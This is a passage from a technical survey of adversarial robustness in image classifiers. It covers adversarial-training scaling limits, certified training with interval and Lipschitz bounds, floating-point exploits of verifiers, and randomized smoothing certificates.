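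Peng's group gained its 0.4 of a point by changing the architecture. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, kept Wang's recipe and studied how best to allocate compute. They concluded that Wang's network was too large for the amount of data used to train it. A network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million, trained on more images with the same compute, reached 71.59%. Another, trained without any real CIFAR-10 photographs, reached 71.7%. For their record result, they trained a network with 366 million weights on 500 million images, repeating some of the 300 million synthetic images.

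### MeanSparse and its threshold

The last row of the table needs a correction. MeanSparse is a filter that Amini and colleagues insert into a network after adversarial training. At many points inside the network, it replaces a feature's value with that feature's average when the two are close. The idea is that small deviations from the average carry little of what the network needs to classify an image, but much of what an attacker adds. The filter raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 71.07% to 72.08% on Peng's network and from 73.71% to 75.28% on Bartoldson's.

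Like rounding, MeanSparse's filter flattens the gradient, and AutoAttack does not work around this. An attack suited to the filter lowered the RobustBench entry's robust accuracy by 2.18 points to 73.10%, a small enough loss for the defense to count as a survivor. But the filter had added only 1.57 points, so on the best known figures the network is slightly less robust with MeanSparse than without it, and the robustness that remains comes from the underlying adversarial training.

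A threshold does not have to mask gradients. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness and Generalization with Dictionary Structure* (2025) tests another thresholding defense with the substitute gradient that the 2018 audit used against filters, and robust accuracy stayed about the same. It also compares the network's gradients with estimates made by slightly changing the input and measuring the output. The audits give reason to discount tests that defenders run themselves, but these are the right tests for a thresholding step.

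*VanillaBench*, which ranks models by AutoAttack alone, still listed the MeanSparse network as the most robust on CIFAR-10 in July 2026. It also found no RobustBench model newer than 2024, so the record on this leaderboard has stood for two years.

### What a robust network costs

An ordinary training step takes about as much computation as three forward passes, one for the output and the equivalent of two for the weight gradient. Bartoldson and colleagues counted 27 for a TRADES training step with a ten-step PGD attack. The attack uses 21 of these, two for each PGD step and one for the clean image's probabilities. Computing the loss on the clean and attacked images takes two more, and the weight gradient for both takes four. Each TRADES step therefore takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, and the extra images also multiply the number of steps.

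Training the 73.71% network, which sorts thumbnail photographs into ten classes, took over 10²¹ arithmetic operations. That is roughly a thirtieth of the usual rule-of-thumb estimate for Llama-7B, about 4 × 10²² operations to train a language model on a trillion words and word fragments. The robust network still misclassifies more than a quarter of the photographs under attack.

Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* compares 186 robust models from RobustBench with undefended ones, including networks of the same or a similar architecture. The table gives the average drop in percentage points. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

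| Test | Robust models | Against a matched architecture | Exact matches only | Against the best undefended model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l2, 0.5 | 20 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity, 8/255 | 98 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 12.0 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity, 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 17.9 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity, 8/255 | 38 | 17.5 | 14.0 | 29.5 |

The matched figures are the most useful, because the best undefended models often have newer designs or far more training data. But the matched figures are approximate. For 94 of the 184 models with a match, nobody had published the clean accuracy of the exact architecture, so *VanillaBench* used a related one, usually smaller. The exact matches show that the substitution matters quite a lot on CIFAR-100.

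The averages also include many old networks. The clean accuracy of Bartoldson's record network on CIFAR-10 is only about two points below the 95 to 96% that undefended networks of its family reach. But it was trained on 300 million extra images that those networks didn't have. An undefended network trained on the same images might well exceed 96%, in which case robustness reduces accuracy by more than two points.

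### A scaling law with a ceiling

If more data and larger networks took robust accuracy from 44% to 74%, perhaps more of both would finish the job. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by training networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million synthetic images and fitting a formula to the results:

loss = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 / D^0.23 + 0.48

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the loss is the TRADES loss on test images under a 40-step PGD attack. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but the 0.48 stays constant. In these experiments, robust accuracy fell almost linearly as the loss rose, at roughly 1.26 − 0.75 × loss, so a loss of 0.48 corresponds to about 90% robust accuracy.

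That ceiling assumes synthetic images statistically identical to real ones. The formula has a higher floor for imperfect generators, about 0.56 for the best one Bartoldson and colleagues used, which lowers the ceiling to about 84%. Giving the record network ten times as many weights and training it on ten times as many images would take a hundred times the compute and add only about four points. Even with unlimited perfect images, they estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, several hundred million times what the record network used. This would take 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time.

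The formula predicts about 74% for the record network, which was larger than any network used in the fit, so it holds slightly beyond its data. The 10³⁰ figure extrapolates nearly nine orders of magnitude further and is at most a sign that scaling this recipe is hopeless. The ceiling is also uncertain. A second formula, fitted by the same group to more of the data, has a floor of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which would put the ceiling at about 87%. Every network in the fit belonged to one family and used the same loss, so a better training method could have a different ceiling.

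Larger datasets and models also reduce the success of other kinds of attack, but slowly. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 vision models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, against visible changes such as geometric masks, with no limit on the size of the changes. The attacks' success rate fell by about 3 points with ten times as much training data and by about 13 with a model ten times larger. These figures don't measure accuracy at 8/255, since hardly any of the changes would fit within that budget.

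### Images that no longer fit their label

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that the test itself caused the ceiling. Their record network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 each classified these attacked images. If we assume that people would classify the other 7,371 correctly, the three people averaged 90.46% accuracy over the whole set, very close to the predicted ceiling.

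The researchers then counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters had named the correct class, or if one had done so with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images, about 7% of the test set. In 39% of those, most raters gave the same wrong answer as the network, because the attack had replaced, for example, a horse with a recognizable dog. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate of human accuracy rises to 96.46%.

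This is a problem for the threat model, which assumes that a budget of 8/255 is too small to change what a picture shows. That holds for attacks on an undefended network, because faint noise is enough to fool it. Faint noise doesn't fool a robust network, so the attacker has to alter features that people also rely on. In images of 32 by 32 pixels, a budget of 8/255 is sometimes enough to do that. Images attacked with an unlimited budget can be easier for people to classify. Six participants in Zimmerli's study still got over 93% right with the heaviest masks, because a mask covers an object without turning it into another one.

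There were only three raters, all from the team that ran the experiment, and they missed more than a tenth of these 2,629 images even in their clean versions, so some of the 10% is ordinary difficulty. The close match between 90.46% and the formula's 90% is probably partly luck, because the formula's figure changes a lot depending on how it is fitted. But some images are invalid regardless of either number, so 100% was never the right target.

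### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

In 2019, Tsipras and colleagues gave an example in which making a classifier robust must lower its accuracy on unperturbed inputs. Suppose an input has one strong feature, +1 or −1, which agrees with the correct class 95% of the time. It also has 900 weak features, each a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0.1 in the direction of the correct class. Each weak feature is almost useless alone, but the sign of their sum matches the correct class 99.9% of the time. If an attacker shifts every feature by 0.2 away from the correct class, the weak features average 0.1 in the wrong direction, and their sum is wrong 99.9% of the time. The strong feature keeps its sign, so a classifier that relies on it alone is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

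The conflict holds for any classifier on such data, no matter how much data there is. Their theorem implies that a classifier with 99% clean accuracy on this data can have at most 19% robust accuracy, because accuracy above 95% has to come from the weak features, which the attacker controls.

Zhang and colleagues give an even simpler example. Points lie on a line, and the correct class alternates in stretches exactly as long as the maximum distance an attacker can move a point. A classifier that follows the pattern makes no natural errors, but an attacker can push every point into the next stretch, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always predicts the same class has a natural error and a robust error of 50% each.

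In this second example, an attacker who moves a point into the next stretch changes its true class. The perfect classifier labels the moved point correctly, but the definition of robust error counts that label as a mistake. Pang and colleagues made this objection in general form in 2022. They argued that the usual definition requires the same answer everywhere within the budget, even where the right answer changes, and that accuracy and robustness can be reconciled under a definition that lets the answer change with the input. The objection also applies to Tsipras's example, where an attacked input looks far more like a typical member of the other class. The invalid images show that it applies to some of CIFAR-10, but most of the images that fool the record network are still recognizable, so a better definition would not remove the whole gap.

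Another reply is that the conflict between robustness and accuracy comes from having too little data. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* shows that, even in a linear problem where a single predictor is perfect on both clean and attacked inputs, training on attacked inputs can reduce clean accuracy when data are scarce. Fitting these extra inputs exactly can change the predictor in directions that the data do not determine. Robust self-training prevents this in the linear case by using unlabelled inputs to keep the robust predictor close to the one produced by ordinary training.

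Results on CIFAR-10 support this reply for most of the clean accuracy that early networks lost. Between 2017 and 2024, clean accuracy rose from 87% to almost 94% while robust accuracy rose by 30 points, so the networks of 2017 were not at the limit of a fixed trade-off. Combining a robust network with an ordinary one recovers a little more clean accuracy. MixedNUTS, a 2024 hybrid of this kind, correctly classifies 95.2% of clean images and 69.7% of attacked ones. Whether the last few points can be recovered is still open. Measuring them would require an undefended network trained on the same 300 million images, and *VanillaBench* had none to compare with.

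## Certificates computed from the network itself

Adversarial training lowers the loss at the worst points PGD can find, but a better search might find worse ones. A certificate is an upper bound, calculated from the network's weights, on how far the scores can move when the input changes within the budget. If the correct class still leads after the largest movement the bound allows, no attack within the budget can succeed.

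Most image classifiers are built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. In principle, a program can work through every combination of units being on or off, and either prove robustness or find a counterexample. Such a program is called a complete verifier. Its running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network, and De Palma (2026) notes in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* that even modern verifiers can't certify adversarially trained networks in a reasonable time.

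Defenders therefore either use bounds that are quick to compute and train the network to make them tight, or build the network from parts whose sensitivity they know in advance.

### Pushing a box through the network

Interval bound propagation produces the bounds that take the least computation. It starts with the range of values each pixel can take within the budget and computes, layer by layer, the range of values each neuron can take.

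Suppose an input has two values, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.3, and an attacker may change each by up to 0.1. One hidden neuron computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and another computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The margin, which is the correct class's score minus the other class's score, equals the first neuron's output minus the second's, minus 0.3.

| Quantity | Clean value | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
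| x₂ | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Margin | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.7 |

The lowest margin from the interval calculation is negative, so it gives no certificate, even though the box contains no adversarial example. Throughout the box, x₁ is at least as large as x₂, so the margin simplifies to 2x₂ − 0.3, which never falls below 0.1. The interval calculation treats neurons as independent, so it combined the first neuron's lowest value, which needs x₁ = 0.4, with the second neuron's highest value, which needs x₁ = 0.6. No single input can produce both. In this example, the method can certify budgets below 0.075, although the network is robust up to 0.15. In a deep network, the error grows from layer to layer, because each layer starts from the inflated box of the layer before.

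Tighter methods account for how neurons depend on one another. In 2018, Wong and Kolter replaced each ReLU with the smallest convex region that contains its graph, so that linear programming could bound the worst case. In the example, this would give the exact answer of 0.1, because neither ReLU receives a negative input. The same year, Raghunathan and colleagues used semidefinite programming, which is related to linear programming but takes more computation.

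### Training on the bound

To train with these bounds, one puts the lowest possible margins into the usual cross-entropy loss. The result is at least as large as the loss under any allowed attack:

loss under PGD ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ loss from the bounds

Adversarial training minimizes the left-hand side, and certified training minimizes the right-hand side. If the right-hand side is small enough for an image, that image has a certificate.

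Training also changes how loose the bounds are. Replacing the two neurons in the example with a single one that computes ReLU(2x₂) would leave the margin unchanged for every allowed input, and the interval calculation would then give the exact minimum margin. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites evidence that training on interval bounds makes those bounds tighter as they pass through the network. But it also steers away from networks in which neurons partly cancel each other out, even when those networks are accurate and robust. This is probably one reason certified networks have low clean accuracy.

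Gowal and colleagues trained networks this way in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018). On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, their network classified 49.5% of clean images correctly and 34.8% under PGD, and they certified 32.0%. So almost every image that withstood the attack was also certified. But Mądry's network, which has no certificates, does better on clean images (87%) and under AutoAttack (44%).

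### Why looser bounds train better

Training with interval propagation, the loosest method, usually gives higher certified accuracy than training with tighter ones. A tighter bound ought to give a better network, because training then doesn't have to guard against attacks that can't happen. Jovanović and Balunović (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, traced the discrepancy to two other properties of a bound: whether it changes continuously as the weights change, and how sensitive it is to them.

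DeepPoly's bounds are tighter, but they can be discontinuous in the network's weights. When a ReLU's input may be negative or positive, DeepPoly bounds the output from below with either zero or the input itself, whichever fits more closely. A tiny change in the weights can switch this choice and make the bound jump. Gradient descent relies on small steps having small, predictable effects, so it does badly on such a loss. Interval bounds are continuous because they involve only sums, absolute values and ReLUs.

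Tight bounds are useful for certifying a finished network but hard to train with. Jovanović and Balunović tried to modify the tighter methods and found that improving one property often harmed another. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) instead smooths the loss computed from the tight bounds.

Most recent methods blend the two sides of the inequality:

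loss = (1 − α) · loss under PGD + α · loss from interval bounds

A small α gives something close to adversarial training, and α = 1 gives pure interval training. The blend is no longer an upper bound on the worst-case loss, but the certificates remain valid because a verifier computes them separately after training. The verifier can use tighter bounds than training did, and if those are inconclusive, it can split the case into subcases by fixing some ReLUs as on or off.

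Two papers from 2026 add a teacher, an adversarially trained network with the same architecture. De Palma trains the certified network, the student, to imitate the teacher's internal features. Melis and colleagues instead train the student to give an attacked image the same output probabilities that the teacher gives the clean one. In their comparison, this certified up to 5.4 percentage points more of the test images than imitating features did. De Palma's students have far more certified robustness than their teachers, but De Palma still describes the gap between certified and empirical robustness as "ever-present".

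### The margin theorem

The other approach limits the sensitivity of the whole network. A function F is L-Lipschitz if its output never moves more than L times as far as its input:

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

Let F be the list of class scores, with both distances in the l2 norm, and let the margin be the lead of the top score over the runner-up. Then no change to the input smaller than this radius can alter the predicted class:

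radius = margin / (L · √2)

The factor of √2 arises because two scores can change at once. If the list of scores moves a Euclidean distance d, the lead shrinks most when the top score falls by d/√2 and the runner-up rises by d/√2, which reduces the lead by √2 · d.

For example, a margin of 0.5 in a network with L = 1 gives a radius of 0.5/√2, or about 0.354, which researchers would write as 90/255. The image therefore has a certificate at the usual test radii of 36/255 and 72/255, but not at 108/255, which needs a margin of about 0.6. There may still be no adversarial example within 108/255, because the network may be less sensitive near this image than L allows.

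Multiplying every score by ten would multiply both the margin and L by ten, leaving the radius unchanged. A large margin therefore gives no certificate unless L is known. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on these networks, illustrates this with one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network classifies the image with a margin of 10.2, but an attacker can erase that margin with a change of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network has a certified radius of about 0.24 for the same image.

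### Building a network with a known constant

When one layer feeds into another, their constants multiply. If the first layer can triple a distance and the second can double it, the two together can increase it at most sixfold. A linear layer's constant is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it stretches any vector, and a ReLU's constant is 1.

For an ordinary network, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is usually too large to give a useful certificate. Twenty layers that can each double a distance have a product of about a million, so a margin of 10 certifies a radius of less than 0.00001. The network's real sensitivity is much lower, because the direction that one layer stretches most is rarely the one that the next layer stretches most. If every layer is 1-Lipschitz, however, the product is 1 at any depth.

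Small weights easily give a network a Lipschitz constant of 1, but they also shrink the margins. If each of 32 layers shrinks the difference between two inputs by 10%, only about 3% of it reaches the output. Designers therefore prefer orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. The training loss also has to reward margins large enough for the target radius.

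Brau and colleagues sort the methods for keeping weights orthogonal by where they apply the constraint. A penalty in the loss is simple but leaves the weights only approximately orthogonal. A formula that turns any matrix into an orthogonal one makes the weights exactly orthogonal, but it must be computed at every training step. The optimizer can also move directly from one orthogonal matrix to another.

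*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) took this last option and reached networks of up to two billion weights, while most earlier ones had fewer than 100 million. An exact step between orthogonal matrices needs a matrix exponential, which takes a lot of computation. Large networks train with small steps, so LipNeXt can approximate the exponential closely with the first few terms of its series. The small errors add up, so LipNeXt replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one once per pass through the data.

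LipNeXt also has to combine information from neighbouring parts of an image. Image networks normally do this with convolutions, which replace each value with a weighted sum of nearby values. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if it has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the channel and, if the weight is −1, flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one position in each direction and uses the orthogonal matrices to combine the values. Without the shifts, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 drops from 85.0% to 62.2%.

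Standard transformers don't fit this scheme because their attention layers multiply the input by functions of itself, so no fixed constant limits their sensitivity. Replacements with such a constant exist, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Certified accuracy today

Hu and colleagues report these results on CIFAR-10, all for the l2 norm. AOL and BRONet are earlier Lipschitz-bounded networks.

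| Network | Synthetic images | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | At 72/255 | At 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL, 2022 | no | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet, 2025 | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, 256 million weights | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| LipNeXt, 256 million weights | yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt, 512 million weights | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

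Among the networks trained without synthetic images, AOL has the best result at 108/255 but does worse on clean accuracy and at the smallest radius. Synthetic images help most at the largest radius, where they add more than 11 points to the same LipNeXt network. Brau and colleagues cite an estimate that doubling the training set adds about 5 points of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the amount of data needed for further gains grows quickly.

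On ImageNet, the two-billion-weight LipNeXt has 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at 36/255. Its certified accuracy is 3.6 points above that of BRONet trained on the same data, but only half a point above that of an 86-million-weight BRONet trained with synthetic images. A second LipNeXt, trained for a radius of 1, has only 41.0% clean accuracy but 22.4% certified accuracy, compared with 14.2% for the best earlier Lipschitz-bounded network in the comparison.

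These radii are small. An l2 change of 36/255, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, moves each value by about two thirds of one step on the 0 to 255 scale. At RobustBench's larger l2 budget of 0.5, an adversarially trained network by Wang and colleagues from 2023 keeps about 85% accuracy under AutoAttack, about 30 points more than LipNeXt's 55.8% at the smaller radius.

The gap is similar for the l-infinity norm. Certified accuracy at 8/255 has risen from Gowal's 32% to a little over 40%, while the best adversarially trained networks keep about 74% accuracy under attack. Part of each gap may exist because nobody has found stronger attacks yet.

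Comparing certification and attack results on the same network shows how many robust images a certificate might miss. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) examined a small CIFAR-10 network at an l2 radius of 0.141 (36/255). The margin test certified 46.1% of the test images, and attacks changed the prediction for at least 33.4%. The remaining 20.5% had neither a proof nor a known adversarial example.

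### Stable but wrong

A certificate guarantees that the prediction stays the same, which is useful only if the prediction is right. Certified accuracy counts only correct predictions, but nobody knows the right answer once the network is deployed. A network that is confidently wrong about an input can still have a valid certificate for it.

Certified predictions are often wrong. One of Murray's networks, which sorts particle-physics measurements into two classes, has certificates for 82.9% of the test set, but only 62.7% of the test set is both certified and correct. So for about a fifth of the test set, the certificate proves that no small change to the input will correct the network's mistake.

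Certificates from the margin theorem have a practical advantage over most other proofs. Once L is known, checking a new input takes one pass through the network and a subtraction, so a system can check every input it receives. It can then reject any input that lacks a certificate, although an attacker who wants to cause rejections may still succeed.

### Adversarial examples inside certified radii

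The proofs assume exact arithmetic on real numbers. Computers mostly use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, so they round after almost every operation. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0 instead of 1. The network that runs is therefore slightly different from the network in the proof.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, turned this difference into an attack on a complete verifier. They darkened an image with a valid proof until darkening it by another ten-millionth would have lost the proof. They then took the allowed change that the verifier found came closest to fooling the network, and added random changes of less than a millionth to it until rounding errors changed the network's answer.

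Jia and Rinard tried 32 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10 on five implementations of the same network, which perform the same sums in different ways. The attack worked in 82 of the 320 cases, and most failures came from the verifier running out of time or from larger differences in rounding. The attack did not work on CROWN, an incomplete verifier. With its looser bounds, CROWN proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust but none of the darkened ones, so there was no false proof to exploit. Jia and Rinard could defeat it only by designing the network as well.

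In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) attacked unmodified MNIST test images under the l2 norm. They moved each image toward the decision boundary in tiny steps until the prediction changed, then ran a verifier on the original image with a radius equal to the size of the change to the image. A correct verifier would never certify that radius. For an ordinary network with 100 hidden neurons, the verifier wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 images, or 15.8%. Another verifier, β-CROWN, wrongly certified 2.6% of images for a much simpler network that distinguishes only zeros from ones.

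Jin and colleagues obtained the 15.8% by choosing a separate radius for each image, exactly at the point where the prediction changes, so it is not the share of certificates that are false at a fixed budget. It also comes from the weaker of their two tests, which measures the size of the change to the image in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so some changes may be slightly larger than the certified radius. The stricter test uses an upper limit on the true size. On linear classifiers for MNIST digits, the highest success rate was 23.2% under the weaker test and 0.16% under the stricter one. Jin and colleagues did not run the stricter test on neural networks.

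No fixed safety margin subtracted from every radius is always enough to cover the rounding error. The error is often around the thirteenth decimal place, but Jin and colleagues built a linear classifier for which it reached about 1,000. They fix this with interval arithmetic, which applies the idea behind interval bound propagation to rounding. Each step of the calculation keeps a lower and an upper limit, rounded outward, and the certifier reports the lower limit of the radius. On random linear classifiers, this reduced the attack's success rate from about 50% in the weaker test and 5% in the stricter one to zero in both. The method corrects the calculation of the radius but doesn't account for rounding when the network itself runs.

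### A correct theorem in faulty code

Much larger errors have come from the software. GloRo, by Leino and colleagues, is a method for training Lipschitz-bounded networks, and its code includes a certifier based on the margin theorem. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) took an undefended MNIST network and repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of its last layer. This leaves the network's outputs and its true Lipschitz constant essentially unchanged, but a bug in GloRo's code made the calculated constant far too small.

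The certifier reported 98.42% certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues then found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images, so the true robust accuracy was at most 11.6%. By the standard for empirical defenses, the claim failed completely. The margin theorem still holds, and the certificates were wrong because the code divided the margin by a number that was not a Lipschitz constant of the network.

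A second bug certified any input whose scores were all equal, at any radius, and an attacker could find such inputs by gradient descent. A third problem is in the design. Software often estimates a spectral norm by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and measures how much it grows. The estimate approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes the constant too small and the certified radius too large. If the estimate is 1% too low in each of ten layers, the radius is about 10% too large.

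Tobler and colleagues replaced power iteration with Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above, and floating-point numbers with exact fractions. They also gave a machine-checked proof that their certifier's code meets its specification. This removes errors in the certifier, but the proof still assumes that the network runs in real-number arithmetic.

### Certifying the network that runs

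Murray tested whether this remaining assumption matters. The margin theorem usually underestimates the safe radius, but not always by enough to offset the rounding errors. Murray found false certificates on all three image networks tested, though only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the ordinary test radii, a PGD search among real 8-bit images found no adversarial example for any certified test image.

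An attacker who supplies the network can design it so that a verified certifier issues false certificates. Murray added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of an MNIST network, then cancelled it in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but in 32-bit arithmetic adjacent numbers near one million are a sixteenth apart, so rounding erases detail that decides the class. The network still had 98.33% accuracy, and the certifier still issued certificates for 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. At least 24 of these were false. Similar changes produced at least 204 false certificates (2.5% of those issued) for a network trained on clothing images and at least 370 (7.9%) for a CIFAR-10 network.

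Murray's repair adds an upper bound on the rounding error to the test. The margin must exceed the sum of this bound and the largest loss possible in real arithmetic, and the bound must hold for every input within the radius. Running the network in 64-bit arithmetic before release can tighten the bound. The table gives certified accuracy for networks that run in 32-bit arithmetic.

| Data | Radius (l2) | Assuming real arithmetic | Allowing for rounding | With 64-bit measurements |
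|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 0.1 | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

The large loss on CIFAR-10 comes from guaranteeing the certificates against rounding error, and doesn't mean that half the old certificates were false. CIFAR-10 inputs are large compared with the radius, so the limit on rounding error is large compared with the margin needed for a certificate. Network size isn't the cause, since a handwriting network with the same architecture loses less than one point. Running the networks in 64-bit arithmetic removes the loss entirely. Murray checked the mathematics with a proof assistant, but the program that implements it has no such proof.

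Precision matters more as networks grow, because large models often run in 16-bit formats to save time and memory. Murray's method certifies nothing at 16 bits. LipNeXt trains in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with two to three significant digits. Brau and colleagues warn that LipNeXt's Lipschitz constant now depends on the arithmetic of the whole system. Its certified accuracies apply to the network computed in exact real arithmetic, and extending them to a network that runs at low precision would take a much tighter analysis of rounding than exists for a model of that size.

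## Randomized smoothing

Unlike Lipschitz-bounded networks, which get their certificates from restrictions on every layer, randomized smoothing puts no restrictions on the network. The defender makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the class with the most votes. An attacker who changes the input slightly also shifts the distribution of noisy copies slightly, which can change only a limited share of the votes. This holds for any classifier of any size, and the defender doesn't need to know its weights.

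### An idea from privacy research

Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, took the idea from a method for publishing statistics about a database without exposing anyone's record. A differentially private program A adds enough randomness that changing one record barely changes the probability of any output. For two databases d and d′ that differ in one record, and any set S of outputs,

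P(A(d) in S) ≤ e^β · P(A(d′) in S) + γ

Small values of β and γ mean strong privacy. Lecuyer and colleagues treated the image as the database and its pixels as the records. If a noisy classifier satisfies this inequality for every change within the budget, its average score for each class obeys the same bound. The prediction is therefore safe if the top class's average score is more than e^(2β) times the runner-up's, plus (1 + e^β) · γ. The exponent is 2β because an attack can lower the top class's score while raising the runner-up's.

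PixelDP produced the first certificates for ImageNet. It put a small, separately trained noisy network in front of a pretrained classifier and fine-tuned only the classifier, which avoided retraining a large classifier from scratch. It reached about 60% certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 0.1, while clean accuracy fell by about nine points. At a radius of 0.5, certified accuracy was only 16%, partly because the privacy inequality gives a bound far below the vote's actual robustness.

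### The exact radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest radius that the vote shares alone can justify. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every pixel value. Let pA be a lower bound on the probability that the base classifier gives a noisy copy the top class, and let pB be an upper bound on the probability of any other class. Then no change with an l2 size below

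R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can alter the result of the vote. Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, because 90% of a normal distribution lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its mean.

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the top class has a probability of at least 0.9. Every other class then has a probability of at most 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. The formula of Lecuyer and colleagues gives about 0.20 for the same values.

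With two classes, the proof is based on the worst possible base classifier that assigns class A to at least 90% of the noise cloud around x. If an attacker shifts the centre of the cloud by a distance d, this classifier's class A region holds 90% of the old cloud and as little as possible of the new one. By an argument like the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a result about statistical tests, the region contains the points that are most likely under the old cloud relative to the new one. For two round clouds of equal width, the ratio of these likelihoods depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of the shift. So the worst classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, 1.28σ from x.

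After the shift, that boundary is 1.28σ − d from the centre of the cloud, so class A keeps a share of Φ(1.28 − d/σ). With σ = 0.5, a shift of 0.3 lowers its share from 90% to about 75%. A shift of 0.64 lowers it to 50%, and beyond that class A can lose. This is the worst case for any network, and real networks will rarely reach it.

Later work connected the theorem to Lipschitz bounds. If p is the smoothed probability of a class, then Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance for any network. This bound is a Lipschitz constant, so the radius is again a margin divided by a measure of sensitivity.

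Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius is possible without more information about the base classifier. For a particular classifier, though, the certified radius may be far smaller than the true one. Suppose a network assigns class B to inputs in a strip centred on x and class A to everything else, and 49% of the noisy copies of x land in the strip. Moving x never raises that share, so the smoothed classifier predicts class A everywhere, yet the certified radius is only about 0.025σ.

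### From votes to a certificate

Nobody can calculate the vote shares of a large network exactly, so the certifier estimates them by sampling:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Classify another 100,000 copies and count the votes for that candidate.
3. Calculate a lower bound on its true probability that is wrong at most once in 1,000 times, and use it as pA.
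4. If pA is above one half, return the class and the radius σ · Φ⁻¹(pA). Otherwise abstain.

The last formula is the theorem with pB set to 1 − pA, which assumes that all the remaining votes could go to one other class. The second batch is necessary because reusing the copies that determined the candidate would bias the estimate of its probability. In the worked example, the candidate needs about 90,300 of the 100,000 votes to support a lower bound of 0.9.

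The number of samples also limits the certified radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same class, the lower bound on that class's probability is 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993. Φ⁻¹ of that number is 3.8, so no certificate can exceed 3.8 times the noise level σ. This limit rises slowly with more samples, since reaching 4σ takes about 220,000 unanimous copies and 5σ takes about 24 million.

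A defender who wants large radii must therefore add more noise, which makes the images harder to classify. Cohen and colleagues trained an ImageNet network at each of three noise levels. With noise of 0.5, the smoothed network was 57% accurate on clean images. Its certified accuracy was 37% at a radius of 1.0 and 0% at 2.0, which is beyond the sampling limit of 1.9. With noise of 1.0, clean accuracy fell to 44%, but certified accuracy was 19% at a radius of 2.0 and 12% at 3.0.

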